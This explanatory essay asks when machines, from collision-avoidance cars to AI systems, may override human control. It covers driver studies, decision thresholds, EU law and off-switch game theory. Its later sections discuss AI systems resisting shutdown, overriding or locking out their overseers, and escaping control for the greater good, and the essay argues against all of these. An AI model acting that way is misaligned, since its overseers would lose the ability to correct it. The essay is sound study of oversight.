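Soft protection relies on the driver to work out why the steering wheel has stiffened. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, conclude that it can be less effective when the driver gets the reason wrong. Itoh describes a driver who crashed despite the resistance, apparently because he thought it was caused by a car he could see in his mirror rather than the one in his blind spot.

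In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh tested 40 drivers with no help, soft protection, hard protection or an adaptive system. The adaptive system stiffened the steering wheel when the driver could in principle see the other car, and took over the steering only when the other car was in the driver's blind spot.

| Experiment | No help | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection or automatic braking |
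|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in blind spot (Inagaki and Itoh) | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | not tested | 3 of 20 |
| Car cuts in and brakes (Inagaki and Itoh) | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | not tested | 0 of 20 |
| Four lane-change situations (Itoh) | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | not tested |
| Four lane-change situations (Muslim and Itoh) | 27 of 40 | not tested | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Drivers trusted the adaptive system more than hard protection, even though the adaptive system allowed five collisions in 40 trials and hard protection allowed none.

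Hard protection did so well because its sensors could detect every danger in that experiment. In an earlier experiment, Muslim and Itoh included dangers that neither system could detect, such as a car approaching fast from further back. Taking away the driver's control gains nothing when the system has not detected the danger. Faced with these dangers, drivers had 43 collisions in 96 trials with hard protection and 39 in 96 with soft protection.

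Experience also changes people's opinions of a system, and their trust can fall even as their safety improves. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 dangerous manoeuvres without the system to 26 when drivers first used it, then to 8 and finally to none as they received training. Trust and acceptance rose after the first training session but slipped back in the last session, even though it had no collisions. The drivers could not see or feel the simulated crashes, so they may not have realised what the system was protecting them from.

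Similarly, a person whose licence is revoked never sees the crash he might have had. He also has to live with the prohibition for much longer than the few seconds these drivers experienced.

### From seconds to years

The same reasoning extends to revocation, although Inagaki and Sheridan did not take it that far. What follows is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate of when real drivers should stop. It needs six quantities:

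- q is the probability that the person is unfit to drive.
- h_u is the harm to expect each year, to the driver and everyone else, if an unfit person keeps driving.
- h_f is the same for a fit person.
- e is the share of this harm that revocation prevents.
- L is the yearly cost to the person of losing control.
- D is the yearly harm that shifts elsewhere, such as injuries to former drivers who now walk.

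If the person keeps driving, the expected harm is q·h_u + (1 − q)·h_f. Revocation prevents a share e of this, and costs L + D. It therefore does more good than harm only if

e × [q·h_u + (1 − q)·h_f] > L + D

Dividing by e, subtracting h_f and dividing by the difference between h_u and h_f gives the break-even probability. Revocation is worthwhile only if

q > [(L + D) / e − h_f] / (h_u − h_f)

Safety gains and the harm of losing control have to be measured in the same unit, such as days of healthy life lost per year. At American rates, an 85-year-old who drives 3,000 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once in 4,200 years. If such a crash takes away 4,200 days of healthy life (about eleven and a half years), the expected loss is one day a year. Adding a day for injuries makes h_f two days. Suppose an unfit driver is ten times as dangerous, so that h_u is 20 days. Suppose also that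 revocation prevents only 90% of the harm, because a few people still drive illegally, and that D is one day.

| L, in days of healthy life a year | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0% (revoke even if the driver is certainly fit) |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 15 | 88% |
| 20 | above 100% (do not revoke even if the driver is certainly unfit) |

Each extra day of L raises the break-even probability by about six percentage points. If L exceeds 17 days, which is less than 5% of a year, revocation does more harm than good even when the person is certainly unfit. Emergency braking avoids this problem because the driver loses control for only seconds, so its equivalent of L is close to zero.

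The result depends just as much on how dangerous an unfit driver is, and a ratio of ten is high. In the 1993 research on Alzheimer's disease that Hoffman and Robertson cite, people with the disease crashed 2.3 times as often as others. At that ratio, even for someone who certainly had the disease, revocation would be worthwhile only if losing the car took away less than about three days of healthy life a year. This is an argument against a car that locks out everyone with a diagnosis, but not against stopping the few people with dementia who drive far worse than the average.

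Using a single L is also a simplification. A fit driver stopped by mistake may lose more than an unfit one, because she would have driven further and for more years. Replacing L with a weighted average of the two losses would raise the break-even probability whenever the fit driver's loss was larger.

### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors have used thresholds of this kind for decades. In Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues' *The threshold model revisited* (2018), the main example is anticoagulant drugs, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. A patient should take a treatment when the probability that he has the disease exceeds

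(RV × H) / (RRR × M)

H is the harm the treatment does, M is the harm of the untreated disease, and RRR is the share of M that the treatment prevents. These correspond to L + D, h_u and e, respectively. If a fit driver did no harm, the two formulas would differ only in RV, the weight the patient gives to the treatment's harms relative to the disease's. A patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as a clot of equal severity has an RV of two, which doubles his threshold.

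Letting patients decide how to weigh the two harms works well in medicine because both happen to them. A driver can reasonably say how much he would hate having control of his car taken away, but he has no special authority over how much a cyclist's life should count.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. This happens if someone defines a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, then uses that outcome again to measure the harm. The equivalent error here would be to define an unfit driver as one who will crash, then multiply by the chance that an unfit driver crashes. To avoid this, one can define unfitness another way, such as failing a road test, and set h_u to the average harm among people who fail.

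A system could also avoid this problem by predicting the person's yearly harm directly instead of classifying them as fit or unfit. Revocation is then worthwhile if the predicted harm exceeds (L + D) / e, which is 7.8 days when L is six. This may suit a car that observes its driver for months, because driving ability declines gradually and the line between fit and unfit is partly artificial. But this approach would need good predictions of crashes, which are much rarer than good predictions of road-test results.

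### If nobody knows what losing control costs

L is the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers have measured depression, social life and moves into care on scales that don't convert easily into days of healthy life, and their figures include some effects of the illnesses that made people stop driving. L also varies greatly from person to person. It may be small for a man who lives above a railway station and large for a widower in a village who relies on his car for most of his company.

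The value of e is also partly a guess, because the evidence on safety gains is incomplete. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society notes that no study has randomly assigned heart patients to drive or not to drive, and that the evidence behind its own guidelines doesn't show how much stopping helps.

Medical researchers deal with such uncertainty by trying several thresholds. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing medical predictions, recommends choosing the thresholds beforehand in discussion with experts and patients, because a single one is unlikely to suit everybody. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which evaluates software that screens for opioid misuse, uses thresholds ranging from 5% to 50%.

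Trying a range of values for L in the case of older drivers shows which decisions depend on its exact value. When the test from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, is used in the general population, 17% of the people it flags are unfit, compared with 84% among drivers already under suspicion. Under the assumptions above, revoking a licence because of that one test is worthwhile only if L is below about 3.6 days in the general population, or about 14 days among drivers under suspicion.

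So if L is anywhere between four and 14 days, a failed test is a good enough reason to revoke a licence when it follows well-founded suspicion, but not when it is only a screening test. Uncertainty about L is therefore a reason to look for decisions that hold across its plausible values, and to ask each driver what they use the car for.

L also depends partly on other people. If a reliable lift service reduced a driver's loss from ten days to six, the break-even probability would fall from 57% to 32%. An authority that pays for good transport can therefore justify stopping people on weaker evidence than one that does not.

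### If one person loses and others gain

The formula adds up days of healthy life regardless of whose they are. When a city takes away an old man's car, he bears nearly all of L, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Some of the burden falls on others, such as the daughter who now has to drive him.

Counting harm to the driver separately from harm to others can change the answer. Drivers themselves made up 57% of the deaths in American crashes involving a driver aged 70 or over. If a driver with capacity may accept danger to himself, only the other 43% of the harm counts as a reason to stop him. With L at six days and the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even probability then rises from 32% to 89%. But one could argue that harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count for more than a driver's loss of convenience. If it counts three times as much, and the driver's danger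 to himself still counts for nothing, the break-even probability falls to 22%.

The 43% is a share of deaths, not of healthy life lost. It probably understates the harm to others, because a child who dies loses far more years than an 85-year-old. Better data could correct this, but the weight of three cannot be derived from data. Anyone who uses the formula has to choose a weight, even if they choose to weight everything equally.

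If revoking a driver's licence benefits the public more than it harms him, the public also owes him compensation. It could pay for his taxis and still be better off, whereas giving him nothing leaves him to bear the loss for everyone else's safety.

### If people have rights

A more fundamental objection is that some decisions should not depend on weighing gains against losses at all. In the table's top row, a fit driver loses her licence because she would hardly miss it. In the bottom row, a man who is certainly unfit keeps his because he loves driving so much. His neighbours could fairly complain that their safety should not depend on how much he enjoys driving.

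Rights could set limits that hold however the gains and costs compare. One limit would protect drivers by forbidding anyone to stop a driver without evidence that he is unusually dangerous. Another would protect everyone else by requiring a driver to stop once the danger to them passes a certain level, whatever he stands to lose.

Canada limits the risk that a driver with a heart condition may pose to others to 1 in 20,000 a year, regardless of what the driver would lose by not driving. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society argues that this single standard has allowed consistent and fair recommendations across different heart conditions and classes of licence. But it also means that a patient with a bus stop outside his door faces the same rule as one who lives 30 miles from a shop.

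Setting limits still requires weighing, because any limit short of a ban on all driving reflects a judgement that driving is worth some danger to others. Rights change both when the weighing happens and whom it covers. An authority can weigh the interests of drivers and the public once, openly, when it sets the limits. Within those limits, the formula can still help with individual cases.

### The value of a second assessment

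The formula so far offers only two options, to revoke control now or to do nothing. Doctors can also gather more information before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, therefore uses two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats without further tests above the upper one. Between the two, the doctor tests first and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

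When L is six days and the single threshold was 32%, stopping an unfit driver gains 11 days of healthy life a year (90% of 20, minus 7), and stopping a fit one loses 5.2 days (7 minus 90% of 2). Suppose a road test is right 90% of the time for both fit and unfit drivers, its errors are unrelated to those in the earlier evidence, and its cost and strain are equivalent to losing half a day of healthy life. The driver keeps driving during the month-long wait for the test.

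For a driver who is 40% likely to be unfit, revoking the licence at once gains an average of 1.3 days over the first year. Testing him first gains 2.8 days, even after the cost of the test and the month of risk. The gain comes mainly from sparing the fit drivers, nine in ten of whom pass. Over the whole range of probabilities, the best choice is to

- leave the driver alone if he is less than about 10% likely to be unfit
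- test him first if the probability is between about 10% and 64%
- revoke the licence at once if it is above 64%

A wide range now replaces the single threshold of 32%, and within that range the right response to suspicion is another assessment. The range narrows if the assessment is inaccurate, expensive or slow to arrange, and disappears if no result could change the decision.

Waiting is more valuable than these figures suggest, because revoking a person's control can be hard to reverse, and once they stop driving, there is no new driving record that might have shown the decision was a mistake. But a fatal crash can't be reversed at all, so the argument for waiting weakens quickly as the danger rises.

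A driver waiting for a test might reduce the risk by keeping to familiar roads in daylight or driving only with a companion. Neither these limits nor the test would do much for someone who faints without warning, because he could drive perfectly throughout the test and collapse on the way home. He needs a medical assessment, and whether to let him drive until then depends on how often he faints.

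## Who should make the decision, the AI system or a person?

Weighing benefits against harms can show when it is worth stopping a driver, but not who should decide. The most cautious option is to let an AI system only warn the driver and report them to someone who can act. A more permissive option is to let it take over in an emergency, provided it then hands control back. The most permissive option is to let it revoke the driver's control wherever tests have shown that it judges better than people do.

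Doctors already only report patients, and the licensing authority decides whether to take away the licence. This division protects many drivers, since Redelmeier estimates that most of the doctors' warnings in Ontario did not lead to a suspended licence. A car that acted directly on its own suspicions would in effect suspend every driver it suspected.

### Only warn and report

The best argument for limiting an AI system to warnings and reports is that a person is then accountable for the decision. An official who revokes a driver's licence can be required to give reasons, and a court can overturn the decision. The system's mistakes also do less harm, because a wrong report only sends the driver to an assessment they will probably pass.

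Judging by the studies that An reviewed, many older people would prefer this arrangement, though they were also open to firm advice. In one study, older people on low incomes expected an assistant to recommend medicines or tell them whether to see a doctor, and would accept its advice if it came from validated sources.

But reports can do more harm than warnings. Older people in An's review also wanted control over what an assistant shared with their doctors. A driver who expects a new car to report him might keep an old one without sensors, just as some patients hide seizures from doctors who have to report them.

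The official who receives the reports may also add little to the decision. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes uncritical acceptance of automated help as one of the most consistent findings in research on automation. If 19 out of 20 reports are correct, an official who approves them all will seem to be doing well, but will take a licence from one fit driver for every 19 unfit ones.

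### Take over in an emergency, then hand control back

A driver who has a heart attack on a motorway can't respond to a warning, and no authority can decide for him in time. Doctors treat unconscious patients because they presume a reasonable person would consent, and a car could stop safely on the same basis. Cahill and colleagues take this position in their design for older drivers.

Margondai and colleagues argue that people need time and effort to resume control when an AI system hands it back. Attention can recover within minutes or hours, but skills fade over weeks to years without use, and only practice restores them. They cite a study in which doctors who look for growths in the bowel used AI routinely for several months, then found growths less often when they worked without it. Margondai and colleagues call such evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", and their own paper offers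 a theory, not an experiment.

If this is right, a driver who wakes up after fainting should not get the steering back until the car has parked. Frequent takeovers could also reduce a driver's skill. After a year of daily steering corrections, the car's records may show that he drives less well than when he bought it.

Margondai and colleagues would return full responsibility to people only once they have shown that they can resume control. This would keep a confused driver from taking the wheel too early. But if the car's AI system assesses whether he has recovered, and never finds that he has, he permanently loses control without any person having decided that he should.

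### Revoke control where the machine judges better

People often judge fitness and capacity badly. When five doctors assessed filmed interviews, for example, their agreement was hardly better than chance. If a machine missed fewer unfit drivers and wrongly stopped fewer fit ones than people do, requiring a person to decide would harm both groups.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) supports part of this position, arguing that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to follow people's orders. Bhargava and Berkey argue against driving once safer self-driving cars are available. Their argument goes further in one respect, but it concerns what drivers ought to do and doesn't give cars the authority to enforce it.

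It can be hard to say whether a person or a machine judges better, because they may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a licensing panel assesses 1,000 drivers, stops 40 fit ones from driving and misses 60 unfit ones. A machine assessing the same drivers stops 80 fit ones and misses 15 unfit ones. The machine makes 95 mistakes and the panel makes 100, but the machine stops twice as many fit drivers. Choosing between them means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is, and being more accurate doesn't give the machine any special authority to decide that.

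An AI system's record also becomes misleading once it can revoke a person's control, because no one can then see whether that person would have operated safely, and wrongful revocations go undetected. A fair trial would have to limit the system to making predictions while people continued to make the decisions.

### Could a machine follow the safeguards that doctors follow?

Doctors presume that a patient has the capacity to make decisions until they find evidence against it. A car could likewise treat its driver as fit to drive unless it had specific evidence otherwise. Old age or a diagnosis alone would not be enough. Engineers can build in this presumption beforehand, so it works even in an emergency. The Air Force's ground-avoidance system does something similar when it shuts off because its data look faulty.

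A machine can also follow the rule of judging a person's ability one task at a time. Emergency braking is an extreme case, because it responds to a single danger without assessing the driver. A system that looks for lasting impairment would need stricter limits on how its findings are used. If a woman can't manage a fast junction, the car might keep her off that road but still let her drive to the village shop. It should not share the finding with her bank as evidence that she can't handle money.

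Looking for a remedy before taking control away is much harder when there are only seconds to act. A car can try to wake a drowsy driver, as Volkswagen's system does, but it can't discover that his new tablets are making him confused, change the prescription and wait for him to recover. A machine that revokes control on the spot therefore skips this safeguard, while one that only stops the car leaves time for it.

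Doctors repeat an assessment on another day because the patient may have changed. A machine can take thousands of readings in a few seconds, but these don't replace a later assessment. A thousand readings of a man with a fever all record the same fever, and a thousand pictures from a dirty camera all contain the same dirt. The machine has to allow time for the man's condition to change and for someone to clean the camera.

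A review by someone else takes even longer. The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and information that the machine did not supply, such as the driver's own account or a road test. A second computer running the same software would repeat the first one's mistakes. An operator who speaks to the driver after an emergency stop could quickly check the decision, but only a fuller review would justify keeping the driver off the road for months.

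A machine can therefore meet enough of these safeguards to justify temporarily stopping a car, but not enough to justify revocation by itself. It could hold the car at the roadside while someone contacts the driver, but the case for holding it would weaken with each day that nobody reviewed the decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Locking someone out of his own car for months would almost certainly have such an effect. The right does not apply if he explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with him, or if a law authorises it with suitable protections. When the decision relies on consent or a contract, he can demand that a person intervene, give his view and contest the result. An automated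 decision may use health data, such as signs of dementia, only with his explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest set out in law.

These rules might still apply to a carmaker that sent a driver's fitness score to an official. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the fitness score if a licensing authority nearly always followed it.

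The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to let people oversee the systems effectively. This includes being able to override or stop a system and being aware of the temptation to trust it too much. But the overseer doesn't have to be the person affected, so an employee of the manufacturer could be able to stop the system when the user can't. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, which must take the Act's oversight rules into account.

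Existing EU vehicle rules restrict sharing data from driver-monitoring systems more strictly than they restrict emergency braking. Drivers must be able to override emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping. Systems that monitor drowsiness or distraction must delete their data immediately after use and may not give it to third parties, so a car that sent this data to a licensing authority would break the rules.

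Requiring a person somewhere in the process may achieve little. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) examines five cases in which the law tried to protect something of value by simply adding a person to an automated process or removing one, and concludes that this backfired. One case is an older European right to fair decisions that preceded the GDPR's. A reviewer with no time, no independent information and no power to reverse a decision would give a driver little protection.

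### Why would a machine let a person stop it?

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how uncertainty can remove that reason. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It is considering an action that is worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot's gain from letting her decide is

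gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here, E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that she allows the action. The last term is the best the robot could do without asking her.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. A person who always chooses correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so asking her is worth 5 on average, a gain of 3 over acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative with such a person, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

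The result depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. If she chooses correctly with probability r, asking her is worth 8r − 3 in this example, which beats acting immediately only if she is right more than 62.5% of the time. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, she has to be right about 94% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

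Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

π′ is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value to her rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of her judgement. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

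Their example of a machine that should not defer is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is a limited ability to reason. A driver with dementia may fall anywhere between the two. Whether the car obeyed him would depend on its estimate of his reasoning, so a car that underestimated him would override him when it should not.

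An AI system can also be wrong about what people value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors that cause this can remove the system's reason to obey a shutdown command. He suggests looking for designs that rely on fewer assumptions, such as one where a small, verified part makes the system obey, so that obedience doesn't depend on a correct model of everything people want.

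Another assumption is that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it and give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system. The assistant knows only which system the deletion program is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

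| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average rises to 1.75. So it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. A similar situation may arise when a car's radar detects something the driver can't see. Garber and colleagues also find cases where giving the person more information makes it best for the assistant to defer to her less.

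### What does obedience cost?

Milli and colleagues study a robot that learns what a person wants from the orders she repeatedly gives it. She makes mistakes, though big ones are rarer than small ones. They prove that if the robot understands how she chooses and what she might care about, it can do better for her than one that always obeys, unless she never makes mistakes. An obedient robot carries out her mistaken orders too. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys, but the longer that robot takes to learn what she wants.

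A robot that sometimes overrides a person can lose its advantage over one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car's model of a good journey includes time, fuel and safety, but not a man's visits to his wife's grave. The car might treat his weekly detour as a sign of confusion and steer him home. In simulations, a robot whose model had such gaps disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

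To guard against this, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first orders (ten in their simulation) and check whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, so the robot continues to obey. They conclude that for now, robots should "err on the side of obedience".

In both models, an outcome counts only if it matters to the person giving the orders. A cyclist's safety, for example, counts only if that person cares about it. The results therefore apply more to protecting people from themselves than to protecting others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person could represent all of humanity, but then someone has to decide who may press the switch on everyone's behalf.

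### If the person is in control of the AI system itself

People also have operational control over AI systems when they instruct them, correct them or switch them off. A system might conclude that the person overseeing it is incompetent or about to do serious harm, and try to take that control away. This resembles a car overriding its driver, but it calls for much more caution for several reasons.

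The AI system would be judging the competence of the person whose job is to correct it. If its values are wrong, it will mistake good corrections for errors, and it will rate the overseer as least competent when her corrections are most needed. A faulty car may also misjudge its driver, but the driver is not usually trying to repair the fault.

Errors could also repeat across every copy of the system. If 1,000 copies share a flaw, a situation that triggers it may cause all of them to fail together. By contrast, if 1,000 doctors each wrongly overrule 1% of their patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten of the next 1,000 patients will be affected.

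The most serious danger is that an AI system could wrongly lock out everyone able to change it, leaving nobody who could correct the mistake. A driver whose car wrongly locks him out can still go to the manufacturer or a court, because other people control the software.

The rule for overruling a patient also gives the confidence the system would need before taking control. If wrongly taking control from an overseer would do 999 times as much harm as wrongly leaving her in control, the system has to be more than 99.9% sure that she is unfit. But a system with bad judgement could easily be that sure and still be wrong, so a high threshold alone is poor protection.

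The people who oversee an AI system can be dangerous too, and a system that obeyed every order would help whoever controlled it. But a system can refuse to take part without taking control, for example by declining to help with a crime while still letting people switch it off.

### What AI companies and governments want

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Anthropic, describes how the company's AI model Claude should think and behave. It says Claude may object openly and refuse to do things it considers unethical, but should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution ranks human oversight above Claude's other ethical values because training is imperfect and could give Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Fortune (2026) reports that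 this priority applies to the current, critical period of AI development.

Anthropic gives users more freedom over risks to themselves than over risks to others. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. This is close to Mill's harm principle, although Claude should still consider the person's welfare.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out similar aims in its Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new version also adds a principle that the AI should cooperate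 when people monitor, correct or stop it, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in their reasoning than in how they want a model to respond when someone tries to switch it off. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but it wants Claude to act on those values only in ways that don't undermine human oversight. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users.

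A model with strong ethical aims might decide that it has to escape human control for the greater good. A model without them has less reason to do so, but its conduct depends more on the people who instruct it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and criticises many of its new examples as too easy, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but training may not achieve this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect it.

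On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement covering human oversight and independent checks.

Under Burnham's principle, AI systems should always remain under human control, even after a long record of good judgement. This is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's or Milli and colleagues'. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more freedom as trust in them grows, and Milli and colleagues recommend obedience only until robots have better models of people.

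Humans can keep control of AI without every person being able to override every machine. A car could brake against its driver's wishes, or refuse to start, and still be under human control as long as people outside the car could inspect its software, reverse its decisions and switch it off.
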